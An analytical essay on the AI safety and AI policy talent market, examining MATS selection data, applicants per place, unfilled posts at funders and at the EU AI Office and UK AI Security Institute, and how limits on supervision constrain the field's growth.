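Mentors rate each MATS fellow on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares those ratings with the fellows' applications for the three cohorts before summer 2026. The applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. MATS summarises this as less than a quarter, though two of the three figures are higher.

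Those figures are also somewhat too high. Each cohort in the analysis had between 55 and 67 fellows, and for the later two cohorts, MATS used about nine pieces of information on each fellow. Nine pieces of random information about 67 people would appear to explain around 14 per cent of the variation by chance. After the standard correction, the three figures become roughly zero, 24 and 12 per cent, so "at most about a quarter" is a fair reading.

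MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that coding test scores helped to predict who got in but not how well fellows did. When a person who got in was paired at random with one who didn't, the person who got in had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Among fellows, the correlation between test score and mentor rating was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

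Both findings suffer from range restriction. Mentors rate only the people who got in, who differ from one another much less than applicants do. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance across all applicants, so that it explains 25 per cent of the variation, and a programme admits the top 5.7 per cent by that score alone. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the people admitted falls to about 0.22, and the share explained to about 5 per cent. The correlation falls because few weak applicants are admitted, not because the score has become worse at telling strong applicants from weak ones.

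MATS didn't admit people on the coding test alone, so the narrowing was milder than in this example. A second effect probably mattered more. Someone admitted with a poor coding score must have impressed the selectors in another way, perhaps through research experience or a deep knowledge of AI safety. Weak coding therefore tends to go with other strengths among fellows, which hides whatever good coding contributes. The detailed ratings fit this explanation. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores received lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations between −0.14 and −0.33). Selection could easily produce that pattern, whereas learning to program is unlikely to make people care less about AI safety.

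The ratings are noisy. MATS found that most of the variation in the four ratings comes from a single overall impression, and mentors don't all use the scale the same way. No application form could predict the part of a rating that depends on how a mentor uses the scale.

An outside test gave similar results and had similar problems. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS research stream, and they gave applicants a five-hour engineering task that they had designed independently of MATS's scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the application score and the task result for the 87 people who finished it, with a plausible range of −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, and MATS expects the correlation would be stronger in the whole pool.

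A programme could avoid the problem by admitting some people regardless of their scores. A student group at Yale came close to doing this. According to *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, the group's interview scores failed for two years to predict how engaged its fellows became, and it then admitted everyone it interviewed. The fellowship was an introduction to effective altruism, so the result is weak evidence about research skill, but a research programme could use the same method.

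MATS's score is good at identifying applicants whom no mentor will want, since mentors ranked almost nobody from the bottom third of those who reached them. But MATS describes fine ranking near the top as largely guesswork. The last person admitted and the first person rejected are therefore close to interchangeable, so replaceability at the margin is high.

MATS also shows no sign of having lowered its standard to fill its places. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average mentor ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for the four cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors may grade against the fellows they are used to, but a programme running out of good applicants would probably have seen some decline in ratings.

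### Rejected applicants who come back

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that in summer 2026 mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants and 6.2 per cent of first-timers. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but 46 per cent of the people ranked. The relative gap was smaller among applicants who reached mentors, where they ranked 25.9 per cent of returning applicants and 14.6 per cent of first-timers.

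Most of the 86 returning applicants on mentors' rankings had presumably been rejected before. Some had improved since then, some had learned how to fill in the form, and others may have been good enough the first time, but the records don't show how many fall into each group. People who expect another rejection also tend not to reapply, so returning applicants are likely to be stronger than rejected applicants in general. Still, rejected applicants supplied nearly half of the next round's ranked candidates, so the rejected pool included viable candidates.

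Selectors also disagree about the same person within a single season. yeedrag scored full marks on the MATS coding test but was rejected by MATS and by MARS, a mostly online programme that pays no stipend. Astra and ERA both made offers, and yeedrag believed ERA accepted about 1 per cent of applicants. In the MATS records, 80 people completed the five-hour task for Anthropic and OpenAI's stream but did not get a place in it, and 29 per cent of them, about 23 people, appeared on at least one mentor's ranking.

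Several programmes therefore spend time assessing the same people. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for strong candidates they reject, so that the next programme can skip part of the review. This would save staff time but would also spread one programme's mistakes to the others.

### From applications to qualified people per place

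Raw applicants per place can be turned into a more useful number with two corrections, one for quality and one for people who apply to several programmes:

qualified people per place = applications per place × share above the bar ÷ applications per person

MATS had 17.5 applications per offer. The share above the bar is uncertain, but mentors ranked 8.6 per cent and showed interest in 23.6 per cent, which gives two reference points. The 15 per cent in the middle of the table below is an assumption, as are the numbers of applications per person and the similarity of the other programmes to MATS in size, bar and applicants per place.

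| Share above the bar | One application each | Two each | Three each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (ranked) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 15% (assumed) | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 23.6% (drew interest) | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The estimates range from 4.1 qualified people per place (bottom left) to 0.5 (top right). Seventeen applicants per offer could therefore mean either a surplus or a shortage of qualified people, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured well. The 4.1 figure can't be right, because it ignores overlap completely. The 0.5 figure is probably too low, because the 8.6 per cent behind it leaves out good people whom mentors never saw or didn't bother to rank.

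The share of applicants above the bar can also change as a pool grows. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications for the winter 2024–25 round and 2,210 for summer 2026. The share of applicants with doctorates fell from 28 per cent to 8 per cent in the latest round. The 2026 education figures total only 75 per cent, so part of that fall may come from a change in the application form. But if the new applicants are less experienced on average, the number of qualified applicants has grown more slowly than the total.

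For policy programmes, the formula can be used to find what share of applicants must be qualified for there to be one qualified person per place. IAPS had at least 193 applications per place. If each person applied to three such programmes, 1.6 per cent of applicants would need to be qualified, and if each applied to five, 2.6 per cent would. These thresholds are low for a research fellowship that hundreds of graduates and professionals want to join. They are less obviously low for a post that requires a particular citizenship as well as technical knowledge and experience of government.

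A shortage of qualified juniors in policy would thus require a very high or very specific bar, while in alignment a moderately high bar and a lot of overlap would be enough. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the field's reputation for training plenty of young technical researchers.

### Fellowships with empty places

A spring 2026 review of the AI safety job market reported that many technical programmes left places unfilled, as did at least a few of the roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy work. Many of the technical programmes accepted fewer than 3 per cent of their applicants. The reviewer took the findings from a study that was still unpublished and promised to release it soon. Without the study's counts, it's impossible to tell whether the typical programme left one place empty or ten.

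If the claim is right, it is the best evidence that there are sometimes too few suitable people even for junior places. A programme with 2,000 applicants for 40 places should normally fill them, so if it stops at 35, somebody decided that leaving a place empty was better than accepting the thirty-sixth applicant. The reviewer read the empty policy places as a possible sign that few applicants met the basic requirements.

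Places can go unfilled for other reasons. Applicants with several offers withdraw late. One mentor may want a skill that none of the applicants has, while another turns away five good candidates. Noisy screening can also reject qualified people early, leaving a programme short even though enough of them applied.

MATS shows how the first of these can happen. Its matching records list 108 acceptances for a cohort of about 120. MATS may have filled the remaining places from its waiting list later. If it didn't, the cause wasn't a shortage of people whom mentors would take, because 63 of them were waiting. But a waiting list only helps if the people on it suit the mentors who still have room.

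Technical and policy programmes would need different remedies in these cases. A technical programme whose mentors don't match its applicants could share candidates with a similar programme, but a policy programme that needs people who can legally work for a particular government has fewer places to look.

### The time cost of applying

MATS advertises one or two hours for its application, but that covers only the first form. yeedrag spent 22 hours on an earlier MATS round, including 13 on applications to particular mentors and three on a work test. Astra took 17.5 hours and ERA took 3.5. The total across seven programmes was 63 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. Most programmes ask similar questions, so much of the writing could be reused. Each further application takes less time than the first, which encourages people to send more.

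The 87 people who completed Anthropic and OpenAI's five-hour task spent a combined 435 hours on it, and six received offers from that stream. If the first form took each applicant an hour and a half, and each of the 804 people who reached mentors spent another five to 18 hours, applicants spent between 7,300 and 17,800 hours on the whole summer 2026 round, or roughly 60 to 140 hours for each offer. For comparison, a 12-week fellowship is about 480 hours of work.

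*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a set of interviews with career changers and employers, gives the example of a job with 500 candidates and a four-hour application. The candidates put in 2,000 hours in total, all but four of them by people who don't get the job. Even if 90 per cent of the applications are AI-written with no real effort, serious candidates who are turned down still put in about 200 hours. AI-written applications also make applicant totals weaker evidence, because they raise the count without adding anyone who could do the work.

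The professional in Pivotal's example, for whom even a three-hour application wasn't worthwhile, would have no reason to start one that took 20.

### How many graduates, and for how many jobs

The spring 2026 review estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships during the year, and its best guess for policy fellowships was in the mid-hundreds. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest four or five new technical graduates for every policy graduate.

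If 80 per cent of the technical graduates worked in the field, as MATS says its own alumni do, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 posts or grants. MATS has had 446 fellows in four years, so at the same rate its alumni hold about 360 positions. One year's graduates would therefore need around five times as many positions as MATS alumni have filled since the programme began. Fellowship organisers have announced far fewer openings for people at the next stage. The MATS Residency takes at most 30 people a year, and Talos was raising money for ten government placements. AI companies, research groups and governments hire many more, but they would have to grow extremely fast to absorb everyone.

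Not all graduates look for work, however. Some are students who return to their degrees, and others go from one fellowship to the next. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes in both fields. About 11 per cent had done another fellowship afterwards, and 21.5 per cent had done another at some point.

Of the alumni of GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which are policy fellowships, 12.5 per cent combined went on to a second fellowship, compared with 7 per cent of MATS alumni. That could mean that policy jobs are harder to get. It could also reflect the design of Talos, which begins with a part-time reading group and naturally leads to something longer. According to *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, most people who go from fellowship to fellowship are applying for jobs at the same time and not getting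 them. The post offers this as an impression, without figures.

### What the 80 per cent figure is worth

MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded organisations or start-ups in the field. Clay's estimate for the nine programmes is also about 80 per cent, but MATS alumni make up a third of that sample, so the agreement is weaker support than two separate samples would provide. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition, to decide who counted as working in AI safety. The sample includes only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who left the field after three months has less reason to list it.

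An earlier survey, from 2024, received responses from 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, or 46 per cent of those eligible. Of the respondents, 78 per cent were doing alignment work. The rate among all eligible alumni could have been as low as 36 per cent, if none of the others were doing alignment work, or as high as 90 per cent, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but the real figure was probably below 78 per cent, because people who stayed in the field are more likely to answer a survey about it.

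That 78 per cent includes people without an employer. While 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment, 29 per cent were doing research independently. Independent research can be valuable, and some of it has grown into new organisations, but people may also do it while they wait for a job, so it doesn't prove that employers wanted them.

A later survey, from 2025, doesn't help much. MATS warns that the 123 respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, so the results are best read as an upper limit. The breakdown by cohort is also hard to believe, because it puts 94 per cent of the 18 respondents from the most recent group at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at leading AI companies.

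Older cohorts are a poor guide to the prospects of today's fellows. The alumni who finished before 2025 entered a field with far fewer graduates, and they have had longer to find a job. Their success doesn't show that employers will hire 2,000 people in 2026.

None of these figures has a comparison group. MATS accepts about one applicant in 17, and many of the people it accepts might have found alignment jobs without it. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, the most common answer, and 30 mentioned a stronger CV. New skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only move one candidate ahead of another for the same post.

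MATS has a reasonable comparison group in the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, whom mentors also judged good enough to rank. If most of those who never got a place are working in alignment two years later, the field had room for them and the fellowship wasn't essential. If few of them are but most of the fellows are, either the training matters a lot or employers are using the fellowship's name to choose among people of similar ability. GovAI or IAPS could make the same comparison for policy, using the last candidates they turned down.

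## Posts that employers could not fill

Fellowships reject far more people than they accept, yet some employers who recruit from the same pool say they can't find enough staff. Few of these employers publish hiring figures for a whole year, so most of the evidence comes from individual hiring rounds that someone involved has described publicly. These accounts show how a post can stay empty, but not how often this happens. Employers who are advertising a post also have a reason to make the need sound urgent.

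### The search for grantmakers at Coefficient Giving

Grantmakers find, assess and recommend projects for a funder to support. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving, which expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year, was trying to hire senior generalists and more grantmakers. The fullest account of this hiring round is *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), an appeal by Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving. He posted it under the username lukeprog on 13 May on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that supplies AI alignment and AI policy with many recruits and donors.

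Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied. It also routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned to. According to lukeprog, when a strong candidate refuses an offer, the organization often ends up with one fewer grantmaker instead of a slightly weaker one. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

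If that is right, these posts differ from fellowship places, where someone nearly as good can usually step in if the first choice declines. Suppose a funder wants six people and finds only four above its hiring bar. If one of the four refuses, it hires three. Each of the four is then almost irreplaceable, while the number of applicants below the bar, whether 50 or 5,000, does not affect the outcome.

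The appeal gave no count of applicants, offers or refusals. "Too few" applications might have meant few in total or few good ones, and these problems would need different remedies.

The number of grantmakers a funder needs also depends on how it chooses to work, so some of the shortage can evidently disappear without anyone being hired. Coefficient Giving had begun to spend more time identifying gaps, planning organisations to fill them and recruiting founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging submitted proposals. It closed one open call for proposals to free up time for this work. A commenter named Buhl asked why the funder didn't investigate its grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, replied that, as far as he could tell, funders across the field were already less rigorous than a year earlier.

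### Thousands of applicants and "not any of you"

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in a comment on 17 May that drew more votes than the post itself. He had earlier asked Hazell why funders couldn't simply hire some of the many bright young people who want such work, and had understood from the answer that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. Alexander argued that the adverts should state this requirement. Otherwise, he said, thousands of very smart people put a lot of effort into answering organisations' appeals for applicants, and nearly all of them learn that the appeals weren't meant for them. He no longer urged friends who seemed suitable to apply. He also asked why organisations he considered worth funding were still short of money.

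lukeprog replied the next day that he didn't fully agree with Hazell's earlier answer. Senior posts and specialist ones, such as an expert on China or on information security, do need several years of experience. Generalist grantmaking posts often suit people straight out of university, and he named four colleagues who had started that way and directed a great deal of money within 18 months. But a team can take on only so many people at the start of their careers before it needs more experienced managers. Hazell then said he hadn't meant that grantmakers must be senior. He thought senior people were much scarcer, and that many bright, well-intentioned applicants lacked other traits the job needs.

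The reply concedes much of the objection. If the team lacks managers, an appeal to everyone will mostly reach people who can't help. Alexander's conclusion may still be too strong, because the four colleagues were the sort of applicant he had stopped encouraging. Another commenter, Jenna Parr, added in September that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The disagreement would have been easier to settle if Coefficient Giving had published how many new graduates applied and how many got offers.

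An anonymous applicant in the same thread suspected that the funder had extended the deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive. The applicant offered no evidence, and an employer that keeps ending rounds short of people has a simpler motive, which is to find more candidates. The applicant's complaint about adverts that list modest requirements and encourage unsure candidates to apply is more convincing. An extra application takes the employer a few minutes and the applicant several hours, so an employer who hopes to find one rare person will encourage far more applications than most applicants would send if they knew their chances.

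### A year of applications in 2019

The same complaint dates back to at least 2019, when a pseudonymous writer published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an account of 20 applications to effective altruism organisations that produced no offer. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the writer guessed that counting the time spent searching for posts and sorting out visas would roughly double that. Four of the 20 employers paid the writer for some of the time spent applying.

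The applicant withdrew from three of the 20 applications. Of the other 17, the longest took 50 hours and ended after a second work test at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The applicant apparently reached the last stage for five jobs, including a chief of staff post that involved two days of trial work. Someone who gets that far five times is probably close to what employers want. There were enough good candidates if each of those five employers hired another finalist, but if they left the posts empty, their standards were very high. Rejected applicants seldom find out whether the post was filled.

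Another job seeker responded with a record of applications made in 2018, which took at least 101 hours and led to three offers. One was for a place on the Future of Humanity Institute programme that had rejected the first writer, so that programme did find suitable people.

The account is weak evidence about alignment or AI policy today. Most of the 20 posts were in research, grantmaking or administration across several causes, and both fields have grown a lot since. People who are rejected for a year are also more likely to write about their search than people who find a job in a month. But the account shows that employers were asking for people and rejecting strong applicants long before AI fellowships had thousands of applicants.

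### Generalists and heads of operations

The spring 2026 review of the AI safety job market found a similar pattern among generalists, the people who run programmes, organise hiring and manage offices. Many openings for them seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially hard to find. The review relied on anecdotes, unpublished data and interviews with five senior operations staff, so the pattern is plausible but nobody has measured it.

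How hard a post is to fill depends on the kind of work. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they tend to want programme managers who already know the field, and senior operations staff with both long experience and commitment to the mission. The reviewer heard that most available candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people who lack that commitment. Fellowships do little to help, because most select for research skills.

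How much these unfilled posts reflect a shortage of people depends on whether the job really requires prior views on AI risk. Someone who has run operations for a hospital or a fast-growing company may do the job well without them. An employer who insists on those views may have good reason to, but makes the pool of candidates much smaller.

An empty operations post can also reduce hiring for other roles. A research group with nobody to run recruitment and payroll may put off hiring three researchers, and those three posts never appear as vacancies. According to the reviewer, a shortage can also be hidden when a group can't find a director and one of its researchers takes the job out of duty. This fills the director's post but leaves the group with one fewer researcher.

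Generalists work in both AI alignment and AI policy, so this evidence doesn't show which field has the worse shortage of staff. The reviewer found almost no public information about the hiring needs of policy organisations.

### What an empty post can mean

An employer can fail to fill a post for several reasons, and each should produce a different record.

| Cause | What the employer's records would show |
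|---|---|
| Too few candidates | Few applicants meet even the basic requirements, and a second advert does no better |
| A high hiring bar | Many people reach the later stages, few get offers, and most of those accept |
| Low pay or poor conditions | The employer makes offers and candidates refuse them |
| A slow process | Good candidates drop out before the employer decides |
| A badly defined job | Finalists have very different backgrounds, and the employer rewrites or withdraws the post |
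| No money or permission to hire | The employer postpones or cancels the post, whoever has applied |

Suppose three organisations each advertise five posts and fill three. The first makes three offers from 400 applications, and all three people accept. The second makes eight offers, and five candidates refuse. The third has nine finalists, but six take other jobs during a four-month process. Each organisation reports two empty posts. More applicants might help the first if some were better than the existing 400. The second should look at its pay and location. The third could fill its posts from the people it already attracts if it hired faster.

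The time taken to fill a post is the easiest of these measures to collect but the hardest to interpret alone, because almost any of the causes can lengthen it. A count of refused offers points to fewer possible causes, but it misses people who saw the salary and never applied. Withdrawn posts mainly help identify jobs that the employer hadn't thought through or couldn't pay for.

Coefficient Giving's round shows signs of at least three causes of unfilled posts. The extended deadline suggests too few applicants, the rounds that end with too few hires suggest a high bar, and the refused offers suggest that some candidates had better options. It isn't possible to tell which cause matters most without counts.

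### The EU AI Office

Governments publish more about their hiring than charities do. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, employs people who test AI models and people who apply the law.

When the EU AI Office launched in 2024, the Commission planned for it to have 140 staff (Eunews, 2024). It had around 85 late that year, according to an opinion piece in the European Business Review, and 100 by May 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). A few months later, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125, with another 35 due by the end of the year, which would have made at least 160. In mid-2026, however, the Commission was still reporting "more than 140", of whom more than 40 worked in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s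 AI Office*).

The Office missed its hiring dates but still grew by about two-thirds in a year and a half. Its targets also rose during this growth. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported plans for 53 more people to handle new duties, so part of the gap between actual and planned staff came from extra work, not failed recruitment.

Two senior posts took much longer to fill. The AI safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. That background is not rare in Brussels, so a lack of candidates is an unlikely explanation for the 18-month vacancy.

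The other post was lead scientific adviser, who guides the Office's testing of general-purpose AI models. The Commission advertised it in November and December 2024 and, as Kroet reports, received dozens of applications. It did not fill the post until summer 2026. The University of Oxford announced in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* that one of its professors had the job.

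Citizenship may have narrowed the choice. The Commission told Kroet that it would prefer a European. EU rules allow it to appoint non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but when it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist in 2023, she withdrew after a political backlash. The Commission also seems to have been unsure what kind of person it wanted. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* describes the Commission's search among its own staff. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* argued that the Office needed people who had worked at leading AI companies. A career official and a scientist from an AI company would do the job very differently, and disagreement over which to hire can delay an appointment even when both are available.

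Transformer found several obstacles to filling ordinary technical posts. Salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, which is good pay in most sectors but far below what AI companies offer. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told the outlet that there were very few European AI specialists, and that many of them moved abroad or preferred other cities to Brussels. The Commission still recruited 27 technology specialists on these terms, in two rounds in 2024.

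Budgets can also leave posts empty. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited people to express interest in about 40 contract posts during 2027. Filling them would increase the staff of the two units concerned by more than half, from the 71 people reported in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. But the posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment. If some are still empty at the end of 2027, the reason may be unrelated to the applicants.

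Candidates for those posts had to register by 8 September 2026. When a post comes up, the European Commission searches its database of candidates and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test and an interview, so someone who applied on time could wait more than a year to hear about a contract that initially lasts 12 months. All candidates, whether for technical or legal work, must be EU citizens and know two EU languages.

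### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute competes for many of the same technical people under different rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute's candidates were used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service, accepted that the institute needed skills it couldn't find elsewhere in government. It let the institute hire small groups of specialists without the usual open competition if they passed technical and behavioural interviews, and later expanded the arrangement.

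The institute also used a special allowance for technical talent to pay more than the ordinary pay scale allowed. An advert copied on Jobijoba offered £145,000, of which £68,770 was ordinary salary and the rest was the allowance. AI companies still pay more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has brought top technical people into government.

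In August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical, while the EU AI Office had a little over 125. As Transformer points out, the institute also started with more than twice the money and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from faster hiring or higher pay. But a neighbouring government found many more people at the same time, which suggests that much of the EU's trouble came from its own rules and budget. At least two members of the EU AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

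British rules restrict policy staff more than technical staff. The AI Security Institute opens technical roles to almost all nationalities, but its other roles follow the civil service's ordinary nationality rules. Some posts also require security clearance. The copied advert required at least two years' residence in the UK, and GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how clearance can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings.

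By 2026 the AI Security Institute no longer looked especially short of people. Its advert for a new director gave its size as approximately 200, which may mean that it had shrunk since 2025 or only that it counted staff differently. In October it listed eight openings on its job board, but at least four were expressions of interest, which collect names without necessarily offering a post. The other four amounted to about two vacancies per 100 staff. They included an engineering lead, a workstream lead and a senior software engineer, which fits a need for experienced people more than for beginners.

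### Counting adverts

Counting adverts on a job board, sorted by seniority, is an unreliable way to compare the two fields because the number of jobs per advert varies widely. The Commission's single call covered about 40 posts, while an expression of interest may cover none. Job boards also choose what to list, so a count partly reflects their editors' views of which work matters.

A count taken on one day has a further problem, because posts that are slow to fill stay on the board longer:

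adverts visible = new adverts per month × months each stays open

The number of adverts on a job board on a given day is a poor guide to how many people employers hire, because posts that take longer to fill stay on the board longer. It is a fair guide to how many posts are empty. Suppose employers advertise 30 junior posts a month, which take one month each to fill, and ten senior posts a month, which take six months each. Employers advertise three times as many junior posts as senior ones, but on any given day the board shows 30 junior adverts and 60 senior ones, so a reader would think employers wanted twice as many seniors as juniors.

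The spring 2026 review cites a count of adverts on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Nearly half of the adverts from AI companies asked for information security skills. AI companies may want many security specialists, or they may want a moderate number and take a long time to find each one. Each advert's opening and closing dates would help distinguish between these explanations.

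## Surveys and interviews of hiring managers

Job adverts and staff numbers don't show why a post is hard to fill, so several organisations have asked employers directly. These studies are small, and nearly everyone who ran one also trains or advises candidates, or was looking for this kind of work.

### What alignment employers asked for in 2024 and 2025

MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) draws on 31 interviews, of 30 minutes to two hours each, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. MATS wanted to test a common claim that alignment mainly lacked research leaders. It sorted people into three types. Connectors think up new lines of research, iterators run experiments quickly within existing ones, and amplifiers manage people and projects.

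Most employers wanted iterators. Safety teams at AI companies had long backlogs of experiments and needed people to run them. Groups of 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers even more than iterators, because their founders could no longer manage everyone. Few employers wanted connectors, since a small research group usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas. MATS concluded that the claim about research leaders was only partly right, because it applied mostly to mid-sized groups, and even there skill with people often mattered more than new ideas.

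One author later recalled that many interviewees asked for about 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the report put too much weight on iterators. That team considered managers its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. The two views are compatible, because a team that wants 50 researchers but has nobody to manage them needs managers first.

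Another commenter compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, because people with new research ideas often start organisations, and interviews can't cover employers that don't exist yet. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about new organisations.

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them on the technical side. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Employers still preferred iterators, but their main difficulty was now a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. Even with money available, a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well.

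This makes employers extremely selective. A senior researcher who can supervise three juniors loses at least a third of that capacity by taking on one who needs constant help. Employers therefore look for people who can work almost alone from the start. They also give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a researcher they trust, than to credentials, interviews or publications. One employer complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. The same employers who complain of a shortage may therefore reject a good candidate whom nobody in the field knows.

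The employers' proposals fit this account. Some found three-month fellowships too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Both groups wanted to know more about the candidates they already had, which would help even if the number of applicants stayed the same.

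Supervision didn't limit hiring at every organisation. Some large organisations had people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal headcount rules. MATS also rejects most people who apply to be its mentors, which seems at odds with a shortage of supervisors.

For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared about AI risk. For research leads, that meant recognised experts who could take a project from the first question to publication. But BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, concluded that the biggest barrier for capable newcomers was a lack of context, and recommended its own free 30-hour course as the remedy. The course suits only people who already have the experience, since 30 hours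 of study can't make someone a recognised expert.

Employers outside alignment also lack senior staff. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), published by the UK government, covers the wider British market and found that 35 per cent of organisations struggled to fill AI roles, with senior posts particularly difficult. Alignment groups may therefore have the same problem as other employers of AI specialists, but less money to solve it.

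Some of the change between MATS's two rounds could be because it talked to different people. But we would expect the need for supervisors to grow after two years of rapid expansion in fellowships, since it takes much longer to produce a supervisor than a fellow.

### How supervision limits growth

In a hypothetical field limited by supervision, 100 senior researchers can each supervise three juniors, so there is room for 300 juniors. Juniors take five years on average to become senior, so about 60 do so each year. Half of them leave the field or never become good supervisors, which leaves 30 new seniors. Ten existing seniors leave in the same year, so the field ends the year with 120 seniors and room for 360 juniors, 20 per cent more than it started with.

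The general formula is

growth rate = (juniors per senior × share who become supervisors ÷ years to become senior) − share of seniors who leave each year

which in this case gives 3 × 0.5 ÷ 5 − 0.1 = 0.2.

That is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes a fifth of all juniors become ready every year. In a growing field, most juniors arrived recently, so fewer than a fifth have completed five years. If everyone needs exactly five years, long-run growth falls to about 13 per cent. The table shows results for both versions, with one number changed at a time.

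| Change to the example | Growth if the training time is an average | Growth if everyone takes exactly that long |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 13% |
| Five juniors per senior | 40% | 22% |
| One junior per senior | 0% | 0% |
| Three years to become senior | 40% | 28% |
| Outside recruits add a tenth to the seniors each year | 30% | 20% |
| Twice as many applicants | 20% | 13% |

If the field already has enough good applicants, doubling the number of applicants achieves nothing. Training people faster and recruiting experienced people from elsewhere both help a lot.

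For comparison, staff numbers at technical AI safety organisations were growing by about 21 per cent a year, according to a September 2025 count. A field with three juniors per senior, where juniors train for exactly five years, could not sustain that rate by promoting its own juniors. It would need larger teams, faster promotion or outside recruits. Some alignment researchers arrive with long experience of machine learning, which probably shortens their training considerably.

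The number of juniors a senior researcher can guide isn't fixed, because supervision combines several jobs. A research manager who isn't an outstanding researcher can still plan a project, notice when someone is stuck and handle appraisals. The 2024 MATS study supports this division of work, and in the discussion below it a co-author estimated that each manager makes room for another five to ten iterators. If managers took on enough of this work for senior researchers to guide five juniors instead of three, growth in the example would rise from 20 to 40 per cent.

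Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. MATS calls this ability research taste, and describes it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Managers without research taste can't supply it, so they can only partly ease the limit on supervision.

### AI and junior technical work

The employers in the late 2025 interviews expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They thought research taste, strategic judgement, work with people and the ability to direct AI systems would become more valuable. Some teams at leading AI companies said AI had completely changed how they worked over the previous three years. They were moving towards agents that could build whole software features without help.

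In these employers' experience, senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers did, because they could spot and fix badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was and built on it until someone had to rewrite the whole thing. So although AI made writing code easier, it also raised the standard for new engineers.

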